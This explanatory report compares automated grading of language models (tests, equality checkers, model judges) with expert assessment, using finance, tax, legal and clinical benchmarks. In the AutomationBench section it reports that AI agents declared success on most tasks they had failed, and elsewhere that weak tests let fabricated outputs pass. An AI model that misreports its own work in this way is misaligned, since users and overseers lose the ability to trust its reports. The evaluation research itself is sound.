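# Automated and Expert Evaluation of Language Models in Specialised Domains

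## How a language model's work is graded and where human judgement enters

A language model is a program that responds to instructions by producing text and, increasingly, spreadsheets, code and actions in other software. Banks, hospitals, law firms and tax advisers want to know which models can do parts of their work. To find out, they consult capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, not whether it behaves safely or whether users like it. Most of these tests are benchmarks. A benchmark has a fixed set of tasks and a fixed grading procedure, so people can use it to compare models.

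Software, a second language model or human experts can grade a language model's output. Software can, for example, compare the output with a reference answer, which the makers of the test know or believe to be correct. The literature calls a model that grades another's output an "autograder" or "LLM-as-a-judge". Both methods count as automated grading, since no person reads the output. In expert assessment, people who are qualified in the field and practise in it grade the output. Experts are scarce and slow, while software and models may miss what a practitioner would catch, so the choice matters most where a wrong answer can look just like a right one, as is common in finance.

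### From a task to a conclusion

In a hypothetical example, an analyst gives a model a company's accounts and asks for last year's free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus spending on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets. Operating cash flow was $420 million and capital spending was $150 million, so free cash flow was $270 million. According to a note at the back of the accounts, operating cash flow included a one-off tax refund of $60 million.

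An evaluation built on this question has a task (the request, the accounts and any tools the model may use) and an output, which is what the model returns. A scoring rule turns the output into a number. An aggregate score combines the numbers from many tasks, and somebody draws a conclusion from it, such as "this model can do a junior analyst's work".

The output is harder to define when a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the environment when the agent finishes. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

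Scoring rules often cover less than the task requires. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) read the test code of all 25 public Integration tasks in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. In 13 tasks, a submission could alter established content from the source data and still pass every test. One task requires a script that uploads a list of users to cloud storage. Its six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the rows with the original list, so a file of made-up users would pass. Three altered scripts passed all six tests but failed once a single check was added.

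Models give different outputs on different runs, so evaluators often run each task several times and must also choose how to combine the results. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts. Its chance of succeeding in all of three attempts is about 42%, as Anthropic calculates, and its chance of succeeding at least once is about 98%. The 42% is the relevant measure for a bank that needs the cash flow figure right every morning, while the 98% is relevant to a programmer who can try three fixes and keep the one that works.

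### Five points at which people decide

People choose the tasks, and this choice alone can change a score substantially. *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 questions about professional documents in ten fields, including finance. The questions came from working professionals, and each was kept only if at least two leading models made a major error on it. By July 2026, the best of seventeen models passed 30.7% of the items. Because the questions were selected for model errors, that figure doesn't show how often the same model would fail on everyday documents. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a similar benchmark for workbooks, also based each task on a workflow in which leading models had already failed.

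Next, someone writes the reference answer. In the invented question, an accountant must decide whether it is $270 million or, without the refund, $210 million, and every model's mark depends on that decision. Anthropic suggests judging a task by whether two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. Reference answers also need upkeep. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, says in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that the latest edition of its factual-knowledge test updates questions that "were ambiguous or had errors".

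When a task has no single correct answer, people write a rubric for it, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, that an output can each meet or fail. For the financial-statement tasks in *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of financial workflows, one expert drafts a 100-point rubric based on professional procedure, and reviewers then test it on all six tasks. One fault listed in the rubric is failing to state that the report supports analysis and is not a final credit approval. This rule comes from how lenders divide responsibility and could not be inferred from the accounts.

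Writing the criteria can take far more labour than grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark for which the maintainers of open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for the first 150. The maintainers decided which faults would block a change from their project and how much weight to give each remaining criterion. In one task, two ways of printing a long warning behave identically, but one fails because it relies on an assumption that a later change to the code could break. Someone who did not expect to maintain that code for years would be unlikely to include this in a rubric.

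Then comes the grading itself, output by output. This is the step that automated grading takes away from people.

Finally, someone decides how the model may be used given its score, such as whether a bank may let it draft credit memos and who must check them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced draft guidance in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST holds that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation, but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

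An evaluation described as running "without human judgement" normally lacks it only at the grading step. People still choose the tasks, write the reference answers or the criteria, and decide what to do with the result. In human-in-the-loop evaluation, people also grade, check or correct at least some of the outputs before anyone uses the score.

### The grading methods

In **exact match** grading, software compares the output with the reference answer character by character. If the reference answer is "$270 million", an output of "$0.27 billion" fails, though the amounts are the same. Evaluators therefore prefer to use this method where they can force a short reply, as with multiple-choice questions. Even then, they have to guess how models will phrase their answers. Artificial Analysis instructs models to finish with a line such as "Answer: A" and uses software to search for that pattern.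 If the search fails, the software tries eight fallback patterns. It always takes the last match in case the model corrected itself.

A looser variant gives credit for how much the output's wording overlaps with the reference's. Garre and colleagues rejected it for GDP.pdf. A response can list nearly the same companies as the reference, in nearly the same words, and be completely wrong because it includes the one company that a footnote disqualifies.

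**Software tests and checks of the final state.** If the analyst asks for a spreadsheet, a test can open the file, find the free cash flow cell and accept any value within a rounding error of 270 million. It can also change the capital spending figure and check whether free cash flow changes. For an agent that works in other software, the test checks the result, such as a database entry or a sent invoice. These tests are fast and repeatable, but they can misgrade work that their authors didn't anticipate. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for.

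An **equality checker** is a language model that receives the output and the reference answer and decides whether they mean the same thing. It accepts "$0.27 billion". This is somewhat circular, because the best available tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are models of the kind under test, but for short answers the job is narrow. People decide how strict the checker is. One prompt that Artificial Analysis used for mathematics allows only trivial simplification, so 3245/5 does not count as 649, but it gives the benefit of the doubt on units, so "64" counts as "64 square feet". That leniency is acceptable in mathematics, but in company accounts, where one table is in thousands and the next in millions, it would let serious errors through.

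Neither exact match nor an equality checker tests whether the analyst should remove the $60 million refund. If the reference answer is $270 million, a model that removed the refund and reported $210 million would fail. The checker also can't reject the reference answer. For example, the prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, includes the instruction "do not attempt to solve the problem" and limits the judge to considering whether the answers match.

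A model judge can grade outputs using a rubric written by experts. An expert writes a criterion such as "states that operating cash flow includes a one-off tax refund of $60 million", and the judge checks whether an output meets it, whatever the output's length or wording. In GDP.pdf, the judge receives one criterion at a time, without the source document or the reference answer, so Garre and colleagues require every criterion to be self-contained. The judge has to do little more than read carefully, because the criteria supply the expertise. It will not check for the refund if no expert has written a criterion about it.

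**Pairwise comparison by a model.** The judge sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one. This requires no reference answer, so it suits long memos and presentations. Suppose one memo reports $270 million in a handsome layout and another reports $210 million with a plain note on the refund. The result depends on the criteria in the prompt and on whether the judge identifies why the refund matters. The verdict is only relative, so one of two bad memos still wins. Evaluators usually convert the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

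**Grading by experts.** An experienced analyst would want to know how the figure will be used. A lender checking whether the company could have met last year's debt payments may want the $270 million figure, because the company did receive the refund. A buyer who values the company at fifteen times its yearly free cash flow needs the $210 million figure, and would overpay by $900 million if they used $270 million instead. Anthropic lists expert review as the gold standard for quality and the way to calibrate model judges, but notes that it is expensive and slow.

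### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

One widely scored composite shows how these methods combine in practice. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Artificial Analysis gives this make-up for version 5.0.1, of November 2026:

| Component | Weight | What the model does | How its output gets a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Produces files for long business projects | Model judges apply a rubric and compare pairs |
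| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carries out workflows across simulated business apps | Software checks the final state |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Answers questions on long professional documents | A model judge applies a rubric |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes the code of open-source projects | Software tests, plus a rubric with a model judge |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Completes technical tasks on a command line | Software tests |
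| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Carries out scientific research workflows | Software tests |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solves research-level physics problems | A grading server checks numbers, formulas and functions |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Answers factual questions on 42 topics | A model compares the answer with a reference |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answers questions from a refined Humanity's Last Exam | An equality checker |

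Tests, state checks and the physics grading server account for 40% of the Index, and models that compare answers with a reference account for another 25%. The remaining 35% depends at least partly on models that apply rubrics or compare pairs of outputs. People do not routinely grade outputs in any of the nine components, but staff manually review any question that still fails after 30 technical retries. The company also chose its equality checker by comparing candidates with human judgement.

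Human judgement enters throughout the rest of the process. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), specialists in data science, product management and corporate strategy, from firms including Google and McKinsey, spent months developing the AA-Briefcase tasks. For CritPt, someone chose to drop the 30 of 70 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, which by design lowers every strong model's score. To fit AA-Briefcase into the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a model's Elo rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,800 becomes 0.65. An all-or-nothing rule, like the one the Index uses for GDP.pdf, would give a very different impression, since the leading model at launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, satisfied every rubric criterion on only 3% of the AA-Briefcase tasks.

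Deciding how much weight each component of an index gets also takes human judgement. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes a Finance & Accounting Index that draws on the same benchmarks but omits the coding and science components, which make up half of the general Index. It doubles the weight of AA-Briefcase to 30%, although only one of that benchmark's four projects concerns banking operations, and it gives 25% to recall of accounting, corporate finance, economics and investments. The company bases these weights on how often each capability appears in a field's tasks. Another analyst might base them on how serious a mistake would be, and rank the models differently.

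The scoring also changes over time. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* page already lists version 5.0.2 of the Index and Terminal-Bench 4.1, which keeps the same 66 tasks but changes the software that checks them.

### Reliability, Cohen's kappa and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated grading of the same output gives the same result. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of model judges, takes the idea from measurement theory in the social sciences, where researchers test it by measuring the same thing twice. Exact match is perfectly reliable, but a model judge may change its verdict from one run to the next, and a human expert such as an accountant may also grade inconsistently when tired.

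AA-Briefcase has a panel of three judge models for its rubrics, but a single judge decides each verdict. Artificial Analysis assigns each criterion to the same judge for every model tested. This makes scores comparable and spreads the judges' biases across the test, but it does not average out a judge's mistake on any one criterion.

Replacing a grader is a rough check on how much scores depend on it. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis moved three benchmarks to a newer grading model. It reported that most models shifted by less than one point on its Index, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The same update also changed the tasks and grader of a banking benchmark, so the new grading model may not explain the whole gain.

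To compare a model judge with an expert, researchers have both grade the same outputs. Here is an invented result for 100 answers:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Expert fails | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 72 + 7 = 79 answers, or 79%, which sounds respectable. But both pass most answers, so they would agree often even if neither read a word. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this chance agreement:

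$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes an answer. The expert passes 80% of the answers and the judge passes 85%, so by chance both would pass 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% and both would fail 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%, for an expected agreement of 71%. The observed agreement is 79%, so kappa is (0.79 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

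Kappa is low because, as the table shows, the judge passed 13 of the 20 answers that the expert failed. A judge that passed every answer would agree with the expert 80% of the time, slightly more than this one does, but would have a kappa of zero. Kappa also depends on the mix of passes and fails. If each grader had passed exactly half the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 79% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.58. Comparing kappas across benchmarks with very different pass rates is therefore risky, and the full table is more informative than either summary figure.

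High agreement between graders would not show that their scores are valid. An expert in a hurry and a model judge can both overlook the tax refund and agree perfectly on the wrong grade. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) similarly argues that reliable benchmarks are only a means to a reliable estimate of the capability behind the score. Hua and colleagues adopt the psychologist Samuel Messick's view that validity belongs to an interpretation of a test's scores rather than to the test itself, so a score can support a modest claim without supporting a larger one.

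*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* lists several ways to assess a test's validity. Content validity is whether the test covers all the relevant aspects of what it claims to measure. For an analyst's work, those would include adjusting for one-off items. Predictive validity is whether scores predict something observable outside the test, such as how many corrections a reviewer later makes to the model's memos.

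Hua and colleagues also offer a rule for requirements that a benchmark's scoring does not check. If the requirement is stated in the task or in the makers' claim for the benchmark, the omission is a gap in the evaluation, and the makers should add a check or narrow the claim. If the requirement comes only from the wider workflow, the score remains valid for what the makers claim to measure, and they should state the limits on broader claims. For example, if the invented question defined free cash flow as operating cash flow less capital spending and was presented as a test of only that calculation, $270 million would be correct and the refund would be outside the question's scope. Leaving out the refund would be a gap if the same question were in a benchmark presented as measuring whether a model can value a company.

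## The case for automated, standardised grading

Supporters of automated grading compare it with the expert grading that evaluators can usually get, so they do not have to show that it beats a careful accountant with unlimited time. That expert grading tends to come from a few busy people who grade a small sample, disagree with one another, and may not be available when the next model comes out.

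### Cost, speed and equal treatment

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests models on the research that junior financial analysts do. Each model answers 450 private questions three times, for a total of 1,350 answers. An expert who spent five minutes on each answer would need more than 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks, to grade each model.

Five minutes may be an underestimate. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025), which describes the first version of the same test, reports that experts took an average of 16.8 minutes to answer each question, at a cost of $25.66. Those figures exclude the time spent writing and reviewing the questions. Checking someone else's figure against company filings can mean redoing much of that work. Model judges can do this checking for thousands of answers in parallel.

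Volume matters because small samples cannot separate close models. If a model gets about half of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score (roughly, how far the score would typically move with a different draw of questions) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

With 50 graded answers, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 7 percentage points, so a ten-point gap between two models could easily be luck. With the 537 questions of the first Finance Agent benchmark, it is about 2.2 points, which was still too large to separate the leading models in 2025. OpenAI's o3 beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 46.8% to 45.9% when each category of question had equal weight, but lost by 51.4% to 52.0% when each question had equal weight.

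Automation also makes it practical to treat every model alike. Artificial Analysis lists this as its first principle and applies the same prompting strategy, settings and criteria to all models. If a fixed grader marks every model five points too low, the ranking stays the same. Scores from two expert panels that met six months apart, however, might differ by more than the models do. This argument fails if the grader's errors favour some models over others, as with self-preference, where a grader tends to favour outputs from itself or its own model family.

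Running an existing test on a new model takes little work, but updating the test takes a lot. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) notes that experts write each question in the main finance benchmarks and write or check its rubric, so they have to repeat this work for every item when a benchmark moves to a newer set of accounts.

### From word overlap to model judges

Researchers graded free text automatically long before chatbots. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, counts how many of the short word sequences in a translation also occur in human translations of the same text. ROUGE, introduced in 2004, does something similar for summaries. Both measure overlap in wording, a method Garre and colleagues rejected for grading GDP.pdf.

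In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues considered these metrics ineffective for open-ended questions. They tested whether GPT-4, then a leading model, could replace human raters. Their MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers.

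When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement by chance would be 50% without ties and 33% with them.

The result concerns which of two chat answers people prefer, and the raters were not asked to check a cash flow figure against a set of accounts. The judges were also strong models, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that the result does not establish that smaller models run on a user's own machines are similarly reliable. Agreement between GPT-4 and people varied from about 70% when the two models being compared were close in strength to nearly 100% when one was much better. Human raters probably also disagree more about close pairs, but an evaluator most needs help with those pairs.

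GPT-4 also graded mathematics poorly, accepting a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. When Zheng and colleagues had it solve each problem first and then use that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3. In specialised fields, benchmark makers now often give the judge a reference from an expert.

### A test on German tax examinations

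*SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) applies automated grading to tax law. The test uses 115 questions from examinations at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, with the examiners' solutions split into 752 statements worth between half a point and 13 points each. GPT-4o receives the question, the full solution, a model's answer and one of these statements, and assigns the points the answer earns for that statement. Testing 17 models required 12,784 of these gradings, which would take one person more than ten weeks of full-time work at two minutes each.

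To check the grader, three people with a background in tax law marked a sample of statements, including 20 that all three marked independently. They gave identical marks on only 3 of the 20. On a scale of 0 to 100, the highest and lowest marks for a statement differed by an average of 38 points. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from the answers rather than the markers, was 0.367, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two of the markers ranked the answers fairly similarly, and most of the disagreement involved the third.

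GPT-4o's marks agreed well with the human marks. Wind and colleagues compared them on 59 statements, averaging the human marks where a statement had more than one. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on how often two graders put a pair of statements in the same order. It ranges from −1 (never) to 1 (always). Tau was 0.718 (95% confidence interval 0.599 to 0.820), which means that, ignoring ties, GPT-4o and the human graders ordered about 86% of pairs the same way.

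This is good evidence for automated grading. A single person's mark depended heavily on who did the marking, while GPT-4o stayed close to the human marks overall and applied one standard to all 17 models. The study has several weaknesses, though:

- At most 20 of the 59 statements had marks from all three people, so for at least 39 of them the human "average" was one person's mark. If individual markers had been as inconsistent on those as on the shared 20, it is hard to see how any grader could have tracked them so closely. The shared statements were probably harder to mark than the rest.
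- Wind and colleagues deliberately oversampled answers that had earned partial credit, where marking is most difficult. People would presumably agree more often across a whole examination, which includes many blank or plainly correct answers.
- Two of the three graders had worked on AI products at DATEV, which provides services to tax advisers, and the third was a co-author with a background in economics. Experienced examiners with a shared marking standard might have agreed more.
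- Tau measures order only. A grader that gave every answer 20 points too many could still score 1. Tau was also similar for each of the four models in the sample, from 0.730 to 0.756, which Wind and colleagues take as a sign that GPT-4o favoured none of them. But a fixed bonus for its smaller relative, GPT-4o-mini, would not have changed that model's figure.

Wind and colleagues themselves recommend using the scores to compare models, and not as definitive measures of legal correctness.

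### Grading without a judge

The strongest form of automation uses no model judge. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes such a test from Zapier, whose software connects business applications. An AI agent receives a single instruction and carries it out in simulated versions of 47 applications, including email, calendars and customer databases. The test has 600 public tasks and at least as many private ones, covering six areas, including finance.

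In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent has to find the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, check the inbox for emails that override it, mark whichever of the two has lower priority as rescheduled in its title, and post a message to colleagues that includes both ID numbers. When the agent stops, a program checks the final contents of the applications but not the steps the agent took.

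The program also checks for things that should not have happened. Otherwise an agent could reach the right person by emailing the whole company. In its version of the test, which uses 657 private tasks, Artificial Analysis calls the required changes objectives and the prohibitions guardrails. An agent that breaks any guardrail scores zero for the task. If it breaks none, its score is the percentage of objectives it met. So an agent that meets three of four objectives scores 75%, and one that meets all four but emails a customer it should have left alone scores zero. Shepard and Salimans would give both agents zero, since businesses "do not want partially completed workflows".

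Partial credit is useful during development. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model, gives both strict and partial-credit scores for AutomationBench because the strict score hides most of the change between successive versions of a model. Its scoring also removes credit for conditions already true at the start, so a model cannot earn points by doing nothing.

The April 2026 results show why it helps to look past an agent's own account of its work. Claude Opus 4.7 declared success in 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. A judge that read only the agents' closing summaries would have had little evidence for telling failures from successes. Final-state checks are also highly repeatable. Shepard and Salimans report that scores typically vary by less than 1% between runs, and this variation comes from the agents because the checks are deterministic.

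A deterministic check repeats its author's mistakes every time it runs. Language models helped write the AutomationBench tasks, and there were too many tasks for people to review each one, so Shepard and Salimans inspected samples. To test whether the tasks were solvable, they also gave models hints about which functions to call, but not which values to enter. Even small models then scored around 80–100%, which suggests that most of the tasks are sound, though some may not be.

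Without hints, no model reached 10% in April. *Ling 3.1 Flash jumps from 3% to 62% on automation benchmarks* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that in October, Artificial Analysis measured 62% on its version of the benchmark for Ling 3.1 Flash, a low-cost open model whose predecessor had scored 3%. The 62% is not comparable with the April scores, because Artificial Analysis gives partial credit. The rise from 3% is a like-for-like comparison that would be hard to get from an expert panel.

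### How Vals AI grades financial analysis

An analyst's answer is usually text, so a program cannot check it just by inspecting a database. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, therefore has experts decide in advance what a good answer should contain.

For the first version of Finance Agent, experts who had worked at banks, hedge funds and private equity firms wrote 537 questions about US company filings, each with an answer, its sources and the steps to reach it. A second expert reviewed every question. GPT-4o then broke each answer into separate checks, which Bigeard and colleagues reviewed by hand. For example, a question about how gross profit per unit changed at Carvana, a used-car retailer, from 2019 to 2024 became five checks: the figures for the two years, the growth rate, and two reasons for the increase. A further check was for contradictions between the model's answer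 and the expert's.

Version 2, from 2026, has 927 questions. The 450 in the test set stay private so that developers cannot train their models to answer them. Each check now has a weight, and some are "dealbreakers", facts or figures that an answer must include to be useful. If the $210 million cash flow figure were a dealbreaker in a question about a company's value, an answer based on $270 million would score zero, however good the rest of it was. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each from a different developer, act as the jury.

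Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* gives these results for version 2.1 on 19 November 2026, among others:

| Rank | Model | Score | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% | $4.83 | 3 min 28 s |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.56% | $5.85 | 20 min 32 s |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.85% | $8.91 | 33 min 0 s |
| 6 | Inkling 2 Small | 67.54% | $0.18 | 4 min 56 s |
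| 27 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.75% | $7.98 | 37 min 38 s |

A bank choosing a model would want to know that Inkling 2 Small comes within two points of the leader at about a twenty-seventh of the cost. It would be unlikely to learn this from a panel that had time for only three or four models. The exact order of the top models is less meaningful, because if version 2.1 still has about 450 test questions, the choice of questions alone could give each score a standard error of up to two points, although using the same questions for every model makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that.

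The main score in version 2 is the average credit per question, so 69.47% does not necessarily mean that 69% of the answers were right. In June 2026, scores were 11 to 13 points lower when Vals AI counted only answers that passed every check. The leader then had 57.86% by the main measure, but better models may not explain all of the rise since June, because the version changed.

### Do benchmarks drift towards what is easy to check?

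Critics object that evaluators who need automatic grading will pick tasks that allow it, so benchmarks will measure only the part of a job that can be checked automatically, and people will mistake that part for the whole job.

This happens in several studies and benchmarks. Wind and colleagues left out examinations that relied mainly on tables, calendars or graphics, although they acknowledge that forms and calculation templates are central to tax practice. *Verify by Doing* (2026), a study of agents that evaluate their own work, used 133 of the 220 public tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional assignments, because its text and document tools supported only those. AutomationBench excludes any task whose success depends on the quality of free text. In the first Finance Agent benchmark, 282 of the 537 questions were in categories rated easy, which mostly involved looking things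 up, and only 47 involved financial modelling.

Version 2 requires every question to have a "single, unambiguous correct answer", and one of Vals AI's own examples shows how hard that is. The question was whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025, and the expected answer was no for both years. The model replied that Centene owed no rebate if treated as a single health plan, but that the rules apply plan by plan and state by state, and that a subsidiary had paid $87.5 million to policyholders in Missouri in 2025. The response failed two checks and scored 60. If the model described the Missouri payment correctly, an expert reading the response might well have changed the rubric.

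Supporters reply that more professional work can be made checkable. Version 2 of Finance Agent dropped most of the look-up categories and added work such as valuing a company against its peers and against past acquisitions. These tasks can be checked but are hard. In June, the best scores on financial modelling and valuation against past acquisitions were no higher than 23%, while the best on simpler categories were above 70%. For tasks that involve judgement, such as deciding how promising a sales lead is, Shepard and Salimans require the agent to record its decision in the system, for example as a score or a status, which software then checks.

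This kind of growth takes expert labour. Maintainers spent at least 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. It also has a limit, which the invented question about free cash flow illustrates. A test writer could make $210 million the only correct answer by stating that the reader is a buyer who wants to value the company. But the question would then no longer test whether the model considers what the figure is for, as a good analyst would. The writer could instead leave the purpose in an email among the files and require the model to record whether it removed the tax refund, so that software could check the judgement as easily as the number.

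A better format works when experts agree on the right decision. It will not give the software a correct answer to check against when they disagree, as with the 17 tax statements on which the three graders gave different marks.

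## The case for assessment by experts

People who favour expert assessment consider it normal for professional work to have no agreed answer. An experienced analyst who reads a memo on the company with the $60 million tax refund checks the cash flow figure, but she also notices that the memo never mentions the refund, decides whether the omission matters to the intended reader, and applies standards that her firm has never written down. After reading a few dozen such memos, she may change her mind about what makes one good. Software can apply a fixed answer key cheaply and consistently, but the key doesn't allow for these judgements or for changes in her standards.

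This case combines three claims that need different evidence:

- Experts detect errors that automated graders miss. The evidence for this is direct but mixed.
- Experts define what counts as an error, and automated graders can only apply standards that came from them. This has the best support.
- People keep the skill of judging only by exercising it, so a profession that stops grading will eventually be unable to check the graders. This is mostly an argument from plausibility.

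### Correct answers that leave something out

Surge AI's *DAYJOB: Tax* (2026), a benchmark of professional tax work, includes a client, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. US owners who have lived in a home for at least two of the five years before the sale can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax. An AI agent correctly told Anna that either date would qualify, but it didn't tell her that she would lose the exclusion if the sale was delayed beyond about the end of August 2027.

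Everything in that answer is true. A checker with the reference answer "either date qualifies" would pass it, and so might a judge that compared each statement with the tax code. A tax adviser would object, because a sale can fall through and Anna doesn't know there is a deadline to ask about.

Some models can also notice the deadline. Anthropic's Claude Opus mentioned it in all five of its attempts, while OpenAI's Astra missed it in all five. The grading still depended on experts, because tax professionals wrote the assignments, the supporting records and the criteria. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of a task's criteria, and the leading model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time. Surge AI sells expert labour to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that expert judgement is needed. But readers can check Anna's case themselves, because the deadline follows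 from the two-in-five-years rule.

In a larger test, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied the clinical notes that AI "scribes" draft from recorded consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 298 pairs, the flawed note omitted a fact established in the consultation, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered statement. Eight versions of a model judge scored the notes. Guessing would give the flawed note the lower score half the time. The eight versions did so in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with omissions.

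Fox and colleagues attribute the missed omissions to the lack of any text for the judge to point to. Asking the judge to look for missing information helped little and raised false alarms. Having a model list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note worked better. The more sensitive of two such methods still missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission, flagging 36.9% of them and 6.2% of the complete notes. It worked only when the model was allowed to reason before answering. Fox and colleagues did not allow this for the eight basic judges because they wanted to match the budgets of working systems. Fox's employer, Composo, sells AI evaluation.

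None of this shows that clinicians would do better, because Fox and colleagues did not give the same notes to clinicians. They cite an earlier experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether these were omissions or false statements. Fox and colleagues also used models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy, most often a missing fact. Comparing a note with a transcript is a stricter test than a clinician would apply, since a concise note can rightly leave things out.

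### Three judgments for a Polish tribunal

A study in law directly compares experts with a model judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment. The official examiners marked the models' drafts, and so did GPT-4o, using criteria from the examiners' documents and the correct legal analysis of the case. The pass mark is 50 out of 100.

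| Model that wrote the judgment | Examiners' total | GPT-4o's total | Examiners' marks for use of law (of 30) | GPT-4o's marks for use of law (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The examiners failed all three drafts, while GPT-4o would have passed them all comfortably. The drafts misapplied some articles of the procurement law and cited others that don't exist. One of GPT-4o's criteria was that the cited law should exist and apply to the case, but it missed these errors. It also barely distinguished the draft by Bielik, a small Polish model, from the other two, although the examiners found that draft close to unintelligible.

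Three texts is a small sample, and GPT-4o is now an old model to use as a judge. In Wind and colleagues' German tax study, the same model's marks were close to the human marks, but it checked only one small statement at a time. In the Polish test, it marked a whole judgment on eight broad qualities. Some of the gap may therefore come from how Karp and colleagues used the judge. Their result is good evidence that experts can catch serious errors that a model judge misses, but it doesn't show how often this happens with current judges.

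### Who decides what counts as an error

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), an early study of model judges in specialised fields, shows how experts' standards can differ from a model's. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of answers to 25 questions in their own field, one answer from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

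When prompted to act as an expert, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians on the better answer 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time. Without that instruction, it agreed 64% and 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the experts agreed with one another 75% and 72% of the time. These models are long out of date, and the samples were small. If each of the 25 questions counted once, as the round percentages suggest, the instruction increased agreement by only one question in each field.

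The experts and GPT-4 gave different kinds of reasons for their judgements. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the reader what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms. The psychologist explained that clients who read such things arrive with a fixed idea of themselves that may be wrong. A dietitian rejected an answer about the ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes because it was more important to explain the dangers. GPT-4 often missed such harms and tended to repeat details from the answers. It also treated detail as a form of clarity, while the experts often preferred short answers. One psychologist pointed out that too much information might make a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder worry needlessly.

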